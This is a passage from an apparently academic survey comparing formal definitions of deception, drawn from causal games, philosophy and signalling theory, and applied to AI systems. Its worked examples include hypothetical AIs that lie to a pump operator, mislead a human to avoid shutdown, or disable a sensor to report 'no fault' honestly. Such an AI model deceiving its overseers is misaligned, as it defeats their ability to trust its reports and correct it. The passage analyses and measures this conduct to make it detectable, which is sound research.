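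The definition in the survey *AI Deception* is narrower. It excludes SmartVault because the AI gains nothing from the human's guess, and it excludes the intelligence report because both parties think an attack is 30% likely. It still covers an unaligned system in the shutdown game.

Ward and colleagues argue that a broad definition is useful where safety is critical, because if a system passes a very general test, we can be highly confident that it isn't deceptive in any way. They accept that narrower definitions describe an agent's behaviour more precisely, and that many philosophers think deception has to be intentional. They suggest two ways to narrow their definition.

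The first is to leave out side effects. Everitt and colleagues had already defined an "instrumental control incentive", which an agent has over something if it can affect its own payoff by influencing that thing. In their example, a system that recommends posts earns its payoff from clicks and may push users towards stronger opinions because this makes their clicks easier to predict. This incentive requires a path of arrows in the graph from the agent's decision, through the thing it influences, to the agent's payoff. The shutdown game has this path, because the system's payoff depends on whether the human leaves it on. SmartVault doesn't, because the AI's payoff is the same whatever the human guesses.

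The second is to require honesty instead of truthfulness. An honest agent accurately signals what it has observed, while a truthful one accurately signals the facts. A definition based on honesty would clear the AI that blocks a report it can't read. But Ward and colleagues point out that an agent could get around this definition by manipulating its own beliefs and then reporting them honestly. For example, an AI monitoring a pump might switch off its sensor and honestly say that it knows of no fault.

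Shkolnikov objects more generally to definitions of this kind, arguing that a deceptive-looking outcome doesn't show a deceptive mechanism. His example is a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. In a quarter of runs it trades on the information and denies doing so, but it didn't choose the denial for its effect on anyone.

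The equilibrium condition partly answers this. If the machine gains by denying its trades, tossing a coin to decide whether to admit them is not a best response, so the 2022 definition doesn't apply to a machine that does this. But the objection still applies to SmartVault. Shkolnikov warns against inferring deceit from a preference for false information unless the advantage of misleading someone contributes to that preference. The AI in SmartVault prefers an unhelpful answer, not a false one, but the human's ignorance likewise doesn't contribute to its preference.

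The broad definition is more convincing as a safety standard than as an accusation. An engineer would want to know that the human in SmartVault is guessing, whether or not this counts as deception, and could fix the problem by rewarding the AI for answers people can use. But calling the AI deceptive suggests a motive it doesn't have.

### When the agent has two ways to influence a choice

The definition also misses some plain cases of deception, which is a more serious problem for the assurance argument. It misses them because one player can affect another in different ways.

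Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, worked out which patterns in a game's graph can give a player a reason to care about a decision. If players never let their choices depend on distinctions that make no difference, four patterns cover every case. Antos and Pfeffer (2012), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, describe them informally:

- direct effect, in which a player affects their own payoff without going through anyone else's decision;
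- manipulation, in which a player gets someone to do something by affecting that person's payoff;
- signalling, in which a player's action conveys something the player knows and the other person would find useful;
- revealing-denying, in which a player controls whether someone else gets a piece of information, whether or not the player knows it.

Antos and Pfeffer used the patterns to calculate equilibria faster, since they could ignore any decision that fit none of them. The patterns don't distinguish true signals from false ones. Ward and colleagues make that distinction for the last two patterns, using the shutdown game as an example of signalling and the intelligence report as an example of revealing-denying.

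Problems arise when signalling and manipulation occur together. "Manipulation" is meant neutrally here and includes an ordinary discount. Suppose one house in five is damp, and a seller who knows whether their house is damp can offer a discount of 2. The buyer's payoffs are as follows, and refusing is worth 0.

| | With the discount | At full price |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a dry house | 1 | −1 |
| Buy a damp house | −3 | −5 |

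The seller earns 4 from a sale at full price, 2 from a sale with the discount and nothing otherwise. In one equilibrium, the seller always says the house is dry and offers the discount, and the buyer accepts because buying is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average. This looks like a standard case of deception, because the buyer of a damp house loses 3 and would have refused if the seller had not concealed the damp.

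The 2022 test doesn't detect the seller's deception. When we add the arrow that lets the buyer see whether the house is damp, the buyer refuses damp houses but still buys a dry one only with the discount. Not offering discounts would be a worse policy for the seller and would change the buyer's choice, so the seller still has an influence incentive. The second condition for a signalling incentive therefore fails, and without a signalling incentive there can be no deception incentive.

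Ward and colleagues concede that, in general, when an agent's influence on a choice serves two purposes, it is unclear how to separate the signalling from the rest without modelling beliefs explicitly. This limitation matters because agents that persuade people often have something else to offer them, such as a better price or a quicker result. It also undercuts the best argument for a broad definition, which is that finding no deception under it is supposed to rule out every kind. The definition finds no deception by the seller, who hides the damp from one buyer in five.

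In 2023, Ward and colleagues proposed a definition that again includes the observer's beliefs, which are inferred from how the observer acts. It also requires that the agent intend its effect on the observer's decision.

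## Causal theory: reading beliefs and intentions from behaviour

In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (2023), Ward and colleagues infer what the observer believes without questioning the observer. They compare the choice the observer made with the choices the observer would have made knowing the facts.

### Belief as acceptance

Philosophers distinguish believing a proposition from accepting it, which means acting as though one knew it to be true. Ward and colleagues treat belief as acceptance and add a requirement. Someone believes a proposition if

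1. they act as though they knew it was true, and
2. they would have acted differently if they had known it was false.

In the pump example, the operator hears "safe" and runs the pump. They would also run it if they knew it was safe, and would stop it if they knew it was faulty, so they believe it is safe. If they called an inspector instead, they would believe neither that the pump was safe nor that it was faulty, because nobody who knew the pump's condition would pay for an inspection.

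The added requirement prevents a contradiction. Suppose the operator has orders to run the pump whatever its condition. They then act as someone would who knew the pump was safe, and also as someone would who knew it was faulty. If acceptance were enough for belief, they would believe both. With the added requirement they believe neither, even if they would sincerely say, if asked, that the pump was safe.

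Under this definition, a belief must therefore be relevant to a decision. A belief that changes no choice doesn't affect behaviour, so the definition can't be used to identify it, and no agent can deceive anyone about it.

### The war game

The main example has the same structure as the shutdown game, but with unequal odds. An agent is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the agent knows which. It defends or retreats, and the observer sees this before deciding whether to attack. The agent earns 2 if the observer doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The observer earns 1 for attacking a weak agent or leaving a strong one alone. In the table, the agent's payoff comes first.

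| | Observer holds back | Observer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Strong, retreats | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Weak, defends | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Weak, retreats | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In one equilibrium, the agent always defends and the observer attacks only if the agent retreats. A weak agent would otherwise prefer to retreat, but retreating would provoke an attack and leave it with a payoff of 1, while defending gives it 2. Since both strong and weak agents defend, the observer learns nothing from the defence and still puts the probability that the agent is strong at 0.9. The observer's expected payoff is then 0.9 for holding back and 0.1 for attacking.

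The observer would hold back if they knew that the agent was strong, and attack if they knew that it was weak. In fact they always hold back, so they always believe that the agent is strong, and this belief is false one time in ten.

### Acting for a reason

This definition also requires deception to be intentional. An agent intends to influence something if that influence was the reason for its decision, meaning it would have decided differently if the effect had been certain to happen anyway.

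This idea comes from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, take an action *a* and a variable V that it affects. They hold V at whatever value *a* would give it and let the agent choose again. The agent did *a* to influence V if some alternative *a′* now does at least as well,

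expected payoff of *a* ≤ expected payoff of *a′* with V held fixed,

and no alternative did as well before they fixed V.

In the war game, always defending earns the agent 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 on average. An honest agent, which retreats when it is weak, would earn 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, because the observer would attack when it retreated. If the observer were certain to hold back, the agent would earn 3 by being honest. The agent therefore defends when weak to influence the observer's decision.

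The same test separates aims from side effects. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. Louis would not plant the bomb if Rufus's fate were already fixed, but he would still plant it if Sibella's were, so he intends only Rufus's death. If he wanted both of them dead and either death were reason enough, fixing only one of their fates would not stop him. The full definition therefore uses the smallest group of variables that would stop him if they were all fixed together.

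An agent can intend to influence an outcome without intending the result. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the death if the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner account for this by defining the intended outcome as the best one the agent considers possible. In the war game, the best outcome is the observer holding back.

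Whether the AI counts as intending to influence the operator can depend on which alternatives we consider. At low stakes, the AI that calls the pump safe would have done just as well by staying silent, because the operator would have run the pump anyway. If silence is among the alternatives, the lie therefore fails the test for intention. Two equally effective lies would also fail if each were an alternative to the other. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller restrict the comparison, for example to doing nothing or to what society regards as the moral choice. For deception, the sensible comparison is surely with honesty. Honest reporting earns the AI 0.8 on average and lying earns it 1, but honesty would also earn 1 if the operator were certain to run the pump, so the lie counts as intentional under this comparison.

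### The three-part definition

Ward and colleagues combine belief and intention as follows. An agent deceives an observer about a proposition if

1. the agent intends to bring about the observer's decision,
2. the observer believes the proposition, and it is false, and
3. the agent does not believe it.

A weak agent in the war game meets all three conditions. It defends so that the observer won't attack, and the observer falsely believes the agent is strong. The agent doesn't believe it is strong, because it defends whether it is strong or weak.

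Two further examples show what the definition excludes. In one, a submarine crew honestly signals the location of a minefield to another submarine, but noise garbles the message and the second crew gets the location wrong. The sender meant to influence the other submarine's course but not to send it into the mines, so there is no deception. In the other, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate mistakenly sees an out ball as in and calls it in. The umpire intends the player to accept the call, and the player ends up with a false belief. This isn't deception either, because the umpire believes the call.

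The umpire example works only if the umpire would have called the ball out had they known it was out. Suppose instead that the umpire has taken a bribe to call every ball in, and mistakenly sees this ball as in. Since they would have made the same call anyway, their behaviour doesn't depend on where the ball landed, and by the acceptance test they don't believe it was in. The definition then counts the call as deception. But the umpire did think the ball was in, so although they are corrupt, on this occasion they told the player what they thought.

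Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that the rule about best outcomes can also misidentify what an agent intends. Suppose a recommendation algorithm earns its payoff when a user keeps watching. The best outcome is for the user to fall asleep with the app running, which the algorithm can't influence. Under the 2018 rule, the algorithm intends only that viewing, not the viewing it causes by showing addictive videos. The 2024 paper fixes this by working out intention case by case, so that an agent can intend an outcome only in cases where it believes its action makes the difference. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* uses the older rule, but a restatement of its definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) requires the agent to have intentionally caused the observer's decision.

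### What changed from the 2022 test

Side effects no longer count. In SmartVault, the AI is rewarded for giving precise coordinates, whatever the human guesses. The AI would act the same way if that guess were guaranteed, so it does not intend to influence the guess. Ward and colleagues later proved that their refined version of intention requires the same path of arrows as an instrumental control incentive, and SmartVault has no such path.

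The new definition also counts the seller who hides the damp as deceptive, which the 2022 test did not. The seller offers the discount and calls the house dry to make the sale, and would charge full price if the sale were certain. The buyer acts as though the house were dry and would have refused it if they had known about the damp. The seller would call the house dry whether or not it was, and so doesn't believe that it is.

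The 2023 definition is also more specific, because it applies to individual occasions when the observer is wrong, whereas the 2022 test applies to a whole policy at an equilibrium. None of the 2023 definition's three conditions requires an equilibrium, so it can cover an operator who trusts the AI more than they should.

Requiring intention also handles accidents better than requiring a benefit, which the survey *AI Deception* does. Suppose an AI gains whenever the pump runs but honestly reports a fault, and a transmission error changes "faulty" to "safe". The operator runs the pump because of a belief that the AI doesn't share, and the AI gains. This meets the survey's conditions for deception, even though the AI did not send its warning in order to get the pump running.

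The nuclear command system still counts as deceptive when it blocks a report it can't read. It does so to prevent a launch, and would block the report even if it knew that an attack was coming. The commander then acts as though no attack were coming, which is false in 30% of cases. In 2022, Ward and colleagues expected a definition based on honesty to exclude this case. The 2023 definition still covers the case, because it requires only that the agent not believe the false proposition, and an agent that doesn't know whether an attack is coming meets that condition.

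### Belief without degrees

The definition gives a worse result in the damp-house example if the seller has never checked for damp and tells the buyer so. With the discount, the buyer still buys, because the gamble is worth 0.2 on average. The buyer acts as though the house were dry and would have refused it if they had known it was damp, so by the acceptance test they believe it is dry. The seller wants the sale and doesn't believe that the house is dry. If it turns out to be damp, the seller has deceived the buyer under the definition, even though the seller hid nothing and the buyer knew the odds.

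The buyer had a belief about damp only because the house was discounted. At full price, they would have refused the house whether it was damp or dry, and so would have had no such belief.

Defining belief as acceptance ignores how confident the observer is. In the war game, the observer holds back whenever the chance that the agent is strong is above 50%, so 51% and 99.9% count as the same belief. In the pump example, the same probability can produce opposite beliefs. An operator who has heard nothing puts the chance of a fault at 20%. At low stakes they run the pump, so they count as believing it is safe. At high stakes they stop it, as they would if they knew of a fault, so they count as believing it is faulty. Ward and colleagues concede that a continuous measure might be more precise than a yes-or-no one.

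A later paper, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), returns to probabilities. It represents an AI's beliefs as the AI's own causal model of the world, and defines an honest answer as one that gives the value the AI considers most probable. By that standard, the operator's best guess is "safe" at either level of stakes, and only the operator's willingness to act on it changes. But this standard requires knowing the probabilities, which behaviour may not reveal.

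People ordinarily use "belief" to mean more than acceptance. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) follows the usual philosophical account, in which believing something means taking it to be true, and suggests that a believer is typically disposed to reason as well as act accordingly. The high-stakes operator who stops the pump doesn't take it to be faulty, and would bet a small sum that it was fine.

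Ward and colleagues reply that acceptance is the relevant notion when agents have incentives to influence each other's behaviour. This explains well why an AI would mislead the operator, since the AI gains from the pump running and not from what the operator privately thinks. It is less convincing as an account of what deception is, because it counts the buyer who knowingly took a gamble as deceived.

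### What behaviour can't settle

Ward and colleagues also concede that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions. Their definition depends on what an agent would have done in other circumstances, which a record of its actual behaviour doesn't include.

The 2024 paper gives conditions under which the right experiments would be enough to identify an agent's intentions. The agent must choose the best policy however its environment changes, and switch policies only when it strictly gains by doing so. We can then guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes course. If it does, it intended to bring about that outcome. An agent that learned to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the far end of the level fails this test for intending to get the coin, because it still ran to the end when researchers put the coin right in front of it.

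Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4. A user asked whether someone having a heart attack should chew aspirin, and the model told the user to call an ambulance. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user to seek help.

Another test was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the refusal means GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. The paper gives two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone and the test result is wrong. Or it may have understood them from the start, and naming the explosive shifted the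 balance between being helpful and avoiding harm, in which case the teaching may have been intentional. On either interpretation, the added sentence changed more than the one fact it was supposed to change.

The same difficulty affects tests of what a model believes, and applying the definition requires such tests to determine whether the agent shares the observer's error. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, also attribute beliefs to a system to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour. But they find it hard to tell whether an experimenter has changed a model's belief, got it to play a role or given it a reason to mislead.

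Friedl and colleagues show that even perfect behaviour in training can leave open whether an AI is honest. Suppose an AI is trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels from an engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. The AI might learn to report what is true or to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies score perfectly in training and give different answers only on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator would err anywhere outside the training data, a training method that doesn't favour one fully capable agent over another can't guarantee an honest one.

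### Beliefs as dispositions

The philosopher Tom-Felix Thormann concludes that a definition of deception should refer to what happens inside the system. Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a 2026 draft, proposes "g-beliefs" and "g-desires", simplified versions of beliefs and desires that need no mind or consciousness. They are internal states with two properties:

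- A g-belief that *p* and a g-desire for *q* work together to cause behaviour that tends to bring about *q* if *p* is true.
- The two can vary independently, so that the same g-desire leads to different behaviour when combined with a different g-belief, and vice versa.

A thermostat qualifies, though only for propositions about temperature, because its reading and its target can each change while the other stays the same. A table doesn't qualify, and neither does an animal's warning call if it always triggers the same escape response. The states must also exist because they play this role, whether through design, training or some other selection process. This allows for error, since a state can be selected to track the truth and still sometimes fail to.

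In Thormann's sense, an agent strategically deceives someone if its behaviour gives them a false g-belief, or keeps them from a true one, while the agent g-believes the truth. The behaviour must also result from a g-desire for them to be wrong and a g-belief that it will make them wrong. If the one deceived is human, ordinary beliefs can replace g-beliefs.

A g-belief must be a state that would lead to different behaviour in combination with some g-desire, but it need not affect anything the observer is now deciding. The operator with orders to run the pump regardless of any fault can therefore be wrong about the fault, and an AI can deceive them about it. The drawback is that Thormann's definition is not decision-based. It also covers a lie that the AI takes back before the operator reaches the switch.

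Thormann's definition requires more of the agent than Ward and colleagues' does. Ward and colleagues require only that the agent not believe the falsehood, so their definition can cover an AI that calls the pump safe without checking the sensor. Thormann requires the agent to g-believe the opposite, which excludes that AI. This requirement also excludes the seller who admits never having checked for damp, and probably the bribed umpire, whose internal state matches the call.

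Thormann's example of an honest mistake is similar. Mary's phone shows the wrong date, and when John mocks her for thinking it is Tuesday, she convinces him by showing him the phone. Definitions that require only that behaviour spread a false belief and serve a goal would count this as deception, because Mary wanted to stop the mockery. Under the acceptance test, whether it is deception depends on whether she would have shown him the phone even if she had known it was Monday. For Thormann, her belief that it was Tuesday is enough to rule out deception.

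The evidence Thormann reviews does not yet settle whether language models have the states this definition needs. In one experiment, researchers told models to lie or be honest about true and false statements, and the models' internal activity differed across all four combinations. Replacing the "lie" activity in the last layers with the "honest" activity made the models answer honestly. In another study, researchers could read from a model's activity what a character in a story believed. Neither study shows that a model lies because it represents what its listener will come to believe. Thormann proposes looking for such a representation at the end of a deceptive answer, then disrupting it to see whether the model gets worse at deceiving.

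## Game-theoretic definitions: false beliefs, worse decisions and lost payoff

Economists and biologists have defined deception without referring to the agent's internal states. They take the observer's reactions as given and work out how a message affected the observer's beliefs, choices or payoff. To judge whether the message left the observer worse off, they need a baseline, such as another message, the observer's prior belief or direct observation of the facts. The choice of baseline can change whether the message counts as deceptive.

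### Lying, deception and damage

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) distinguishes three properties of a message. In its basic model, an agent that knows the state of the world sends one message to an observer who doesn't, and the observer then makes one decision.

A message is a *lie* if its accepted meaning is false as far as the agent knows, regardless of how the observer reacts. A seller who exaggerates a product's quality is lying even if every buyer expects the exaggeration and discounts it.

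*Deception* depends on what the observer believes after the message, compared with what they would have believed after another message the agent could have sent. Write μ(· | m) for the observer's belief after message m. Under Sobel's Definition 4, m is deceptive in state θ if there is another message n, after which the observer would give θ some probability, such that

μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ

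where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a belief that gives θ no probability at all. In other words, m leaves the observer with the belief that n would have produced, diluted with something entirely false. The odds of the truth against each alternative are then no better after m than after n, and against at least one alternative they are worse.

Suppose the AI in the pump example always says "safe" when the pump is safe, but says "safe" or "faulty" equally often when the pump is faulty, and the operator knows this. The operator is certain of a fault after hearing "faulty", and puts the chance of one at 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11%, after hearing "safe". When the pump is faulty, "safe" is therefore deceptive, with p equal to 1/9 and ρ equal to certainty that the pump is safe. The AI deceives the operator each time it lies, even though the operator reasons perfectly and knows how often it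 lies. Sobel's two-state example has the same structure.

*Damage* depends on the decision. Let y(m) be what the observer does after m, and let U be the observer's payoff. Then m is damaging in state θ if there is another message n such that

U(θ, y(m)) < U(θ, y(n)).

The full definition also holds the agent's other actions fixed, so damage excludes harm that the agent inflicts directly, such as by keeping money it could have shared.

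After hearing the lie, the operator believes there is an 11% chance of a fault. At low stakes, this is below their break-even point of 25%, so they run the faulty pump and lose 3. They would have stopped it if they had heard "faulty", so the lie is damaging. At high stakes, the break-even point is 10%, so the operator stops the pump whichever message they hear. The lie is still deceptive because their belief is just as far from the truth, but it does no damage.

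Sobel gives a purer case of deception that changes no action. The state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the observer tries to choose an action as close to it as possible. The agent always sends the same message, so the observer learns nothing and chooses 0.5. After any other message, the observer would conclude that the number was exactly 0.5 and also choose 0.5. When the number is 0.5, the usual message is deceptive because any other would have revealed the truth, but the observer makes the right choice either way.

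### Why Sobel leaves out the consequences

Sobel's three terms follow the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between what a speaker says, how the hearer interprets it and what happens as a result. Keeping deception separate from its consequences makes it possible to prove when deception does harm. It also allows for deception that helps, as when a doctor spares a patient the details of a terminal diagnosis. Sobel accepts that a consumer regulator has good reason to require a material effect, and says his term "damage" covers this requirement.

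Under Sobel's definition, an observer who ignores the agent can't be deceived, and an agent with a finite set of messages always has at least one that isn't deceptive. But a truthful message can still be deceptive. In an earlier model of his, an agent whose interests oppose the observer's tells the truth at first, which makes the observer wrongly confident that their interests agree. The agent then exploits that trust.

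The definition also depends on how the observer would react to messages the agent never sends. In the low-stakes equilibrium, the AI always says "safe" and the operator always runs the pump. Saying "safe" on a faulty day is deceptive if the operator would have believed a report of a fault, but not if they would have ignored it. Both cases produce the same transcripts, so an auditor couldn't tell them apart without testing how the operator responds to a warning.

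Sobel treats the agent's side separately, calling a deceptive message a *bluff* if the agent would have done better by behaving differently had the observer known the truth. A weak agent that defends itself in the war game is bluffing, because it would rather retreat from an observer who knew it was weak. The AI that lies about the pump isn't bluffing, because its payoff would be 0 whatever it told a fully informed operator. More generally, Sobel proves that there are no bluffs at equilibrium when messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff. Defining deception as bluffing therefore works poorly for ordinary conversation.

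### When deceptive messages do harm

With only two possible states, a less accurate belief can't lead to a better choice in the true state, so deception causes no damage only when the choice doesn't change, as in the high-stakes case. With three states, a less accurate belief can lead to a better choice, and damage can occur even when the belief becomes more accurate.

Suppose the pump can have a leaking seal or a failing motor, and the AI can only stay silent or blame the motor. In fact the seal is leaking.

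| | Leaking seal | Failing motor | No fault | Operator's choice at low stakes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI stays silent | 16% | 4% | 80% | Run | −3 |
| AI blames the motor | 8% | 52% | 40% | Stop | 0 |

Blaming the motor is deceptive because it halves the probability the operator assigns to the true state and moves the other half to a false one. But it also gets the operator to stop the pump, which is the right decision. Silence isn't deceptive under Definition 4, but it is damaging because the other message would have led to a better decision.

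Sobel gives two conditions that rule this out, apart from complications when the observer is indifferent between choices. One restricts the observer's payoffs so that each state has its own right action and every other action earns nothing. Suppose the operator has to decide which part to replace, if any. They make the right repair only if its value, multiplied by the probability that it is the right one, is higher than for every alternative. A deceptive message never raises the probability of the true fault relative to the alternatives, so it can't lead to the right repair when the message we compare it with would not. Conversely, if a message isn't deceptive, some payoffs of this kind make it better for the observer than any other message.

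The other condition restricts the beliefs and allows any payoffs. A message is *strongly deceptive* if another message would have produced a mixture of the belief this one produces and certainty about the truth. If a strongly deceptive message also changes the observer's choice, it harms the observer whatever the payoffs are. Strongly deceptive messages are uncommon when there are more than two states, because the two beliefs and certainty about the truth must lie on a straight line. Blaming the motor doesn't qualify, because silence would have changed the relative probabilities of the two false possibilities as well as the probability of the truth.

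Sobel also proves that an agent whose payoffs always match the observer's sends no damaging message at equilibrium, because the agent would prefer any message that led the observer to a better decision.

### Choosing the definition to suit the decision

*On the Relation Between Damage and Deception* (Sobel, 2023) extends these results to a family of definitions. Each definition ranks beliefs by how far they are from the truth and corresponds to a class of observers. One belief is more deceptive than another exactly when acting on it leaves no observer in that class better off and at least one worse off.

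| Type of deception | What makes one belief worse than another | Matching class of observers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The other belief is a mixture of this one and certainty about the truth | All observers |
| Proportional (Definition 4) | The truth has worse odds against some alternative and better odds against none | Those with a different right action in each state |
| Binary-action | The wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is more probable | Those who accept or reject a proposal |
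| Kullback–Leibler | The true state is less probable | Those with logarithmic payoffs |

Another definition covers observers who decide how much of something to buy. Strong deception is the most cautious definition because it requires no assumptions about the observer, but it does not rank most pairs of beliefs. We can rank more pairs if we know more about the observer's decision.

When the operator is deciding whether to run or stop the pump, the choice is to accept or reject, so the binary-action definition applies. Under that definition, silence about the leaking seal is deceptive because it leaves the operator thinking the pump is probably fine, but blaming the motor is not deceptive. If the operator is instead choosing a part to replace, the proportional definition applies, and blaming the motor is deceptive while silence is not. Sobel's definitions refer only to beliefs, but choosing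 one of them requires knowing what the observer is deciding, which a decision-based definition also requires.

### Penalties for lies and penalties for false beliefs

In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) build on Sobel's distinction to ask which of the two an organisation should penalise. In their model, a sender has private information s about a quantity and wants the receiver to think the quantity is high. The shared language is imperfect, so the literally truthful report is s + x, where x is noise. In one example, s is a job applicant's ability and s + x is what the applicant's grades show.

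The sender chooses a report r and pays two penalties:

- a lying cost, (c/2)(r − s − x)², which grows with the distance from the literally truthful report;
- a deception cost, (e/2)(P − E)², which grows with the gap between the receiver's belief P and the sender's own expectation E.

Raising the lying cost makes the sender exaggerate less but pass on more of the noise, so the receiver learns less. Raising the deception cost makes the sender filter out the noise, which makes the report more informative but also more exaggerated. The exaggeration does not mislead the receiver on average, because the receiver expects it and subtracts it.

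If each extra unit in the report raises the receiver's belief by β, the sender exaggerates by β / c on average, where c is the lying cost. As c approaches zero, the receiver learns everything the sender knows, but the exaggeration and the sender's total cost grow without limit. Bertomeu and Cheynel recommend a high penalty for deception and some tolerance for lying to achieve nearly full communication at the lowest cost to the sender.

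In this model, the receiver's belief is also their action, so the penalty applies to the belief they act on. A real auditor would have to find out both what the observer believed when they acted and what the sender expected. Checking a report against its literal meaning is much easier, which may be why organisations so often do only that.

### Payoff lost by listening

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, include the observer's payoff in the definition itself. In their example, Sam is selling a house and Luca has to decide whether to sign up for a viewing. Luca starts with a prior belief about the house and updates it after each message, using a possibly mistaken idea of how Sam chooses what to say. At each step, Luca takes the action that seems best. Luca's regret is

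regret = Σₜ (expected payoff from acting on the prior belief − expected payoff from acting on the belief at time t)

with both payoffs calculated for the house as it really is. Sam is deceptive if the regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. (The paper's printed equation subtracts in the opposite order, which contradicts its explanation that positive regret means deception.) Put simply, Sam has deceived Luca if Luca would have done better by never talking to Sam.

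Regret adds up the losses from each choice, based on what the observer believed at the time, so a later correction doesn't erase an earlier loss. The payoff can also be the accuracy of the observer's beliefs. If the seller lies about the garage and then admits it, the buyer is wrong about one fact at the first step and none at the second. The belief regret is 1 + 0 = 1, whereas belief misalignment was 0.

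Because regret is summed across decisions, good advice can offset bad advice. An adviser who lowers a client's payoff by 9 on one decision and raises it by 10 on another has a regret of −1 and counts as altruistic, even if the bad advice was a deliberate lie. To detect the lie, we have to look at each decision separately.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared the definition with human judgement. They showed 50 people ten random exchanges from each of three situations, 1,500 in total, and asked them to rate each for deceptiveness from 1 to 5. A language model had turned the speakers' moves into natural text. The table gives the correlations with the human ratings.

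| Situation | Task regret | Belief regret | Both combined | GPT-4's own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a house | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Belief regret tracked people's ratings better than task regret did in all three situations, and the two together did best. But the researchers fitted the combination to the ratings by regression, so we would expect it to do at least slightly better than either measure alone. The paper reports no test on ratings left out of the fit. The combination accounts for only about half of the variation in the housing ratings and 14% in the nutrition ratings.

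This is some evidence against defining deception by lost payoff alone, since people seem to call a lie deceptive even when the listener loses nothing. But the payoff measure's weakness may come partly from its comparison with the prior, which gives a score of zero to any lie that leaves the listener doing what they would have done anyway. The study didn't include a payoff measure with a different baseline.

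Abdulhai and colleagues leave open whether an agent is deceptive if it makes the observer's beliefs slightly worse overall but better on the points that matter for the task. Telling a pump's operator that the motor has failed when a seal is leaking is roughly such a case, because it misleads them about which part has failed but brings them closer to knowing that they should stop the pump.

### Signals that pay the sender

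Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signals of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Many biologists want to call this deception without attributing intentions to the firefly, so they instead require that the signal benefit the sender. If a misleading signal benefits the sender, selection will maintain it, so the receiver's mistake is not accidental.

Definitions of this kind include the receiver's response, as does the 2021 definition by Kenton and colleagues, which *AI Deception* groups with theories of animal signalling. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, place the biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki in the same tradition. Searcy and Nowicki require the sender to benefit from a misleading signal but don't require the receiver to lose by it.

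The philosopher Brian Skyrms's definition of deception requires a loss to the receiver. A signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender uses it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. Skyrms measures both the benefit and the expense against what would have happened if the receiver had known the true state.

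Fallis and Lewis illustrate the definition with one of Skyrms's games. Females of an imaginary species are equally likely to be terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, and a male must choose where to mate without knowing which type he has met. The female's payoff is listed first.

| | Land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
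| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Terrestrial and amphibious females send one signal, and aquatic females send another. A male who receives the shared signal assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of those two types and chooses the beach. By Skyrms's definition, an amphibious female has deceived him, because her signal raised the probability that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2, she gets 10 instead of 2, and he gets 8 instead of 10.

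Fallis and Lewis reply that the signal only ruled out a false possibility. If a ball is under one of three cups and you find one empty, your probability for each of the other two goes up, including the wrong one, but nobody has misled you. Fallis and Lewis would call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

Measures of lost payoff also have trouble with the same signal. Without it, the male would have chosen the water, which has the highest average payoff, 6.7. That is the right choice for an amphibious female, so following the signal loses him 2 under the 2024 regret definition. The signal is also damaging in Sobel's sense, because the false signal "aquatic" would have led him to choose the water. But the signal he received contained nothing false, and across all three types the signals raise his average payoff to 8.7. A loss on one occasion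 is weak evidence of deception unless the belief that led to it was also worse.

This conclusion is harder to accept in the case of the fireflies. Once the imitation is well established and the males have adapted to it, the signal raises the probability of a mate and of a predator in the same proportion, and rules out only the absence of both. Fallis and Lewis accept that the signal is then no longer deceptive, though it was when the imitation began. A male that flies to a predator loses far more than a male that goes to the beach, but the two signals have the same effect on accuracy. A payoff test that classes the predator's signal as deceptive must also class the harmless one as deceptive.

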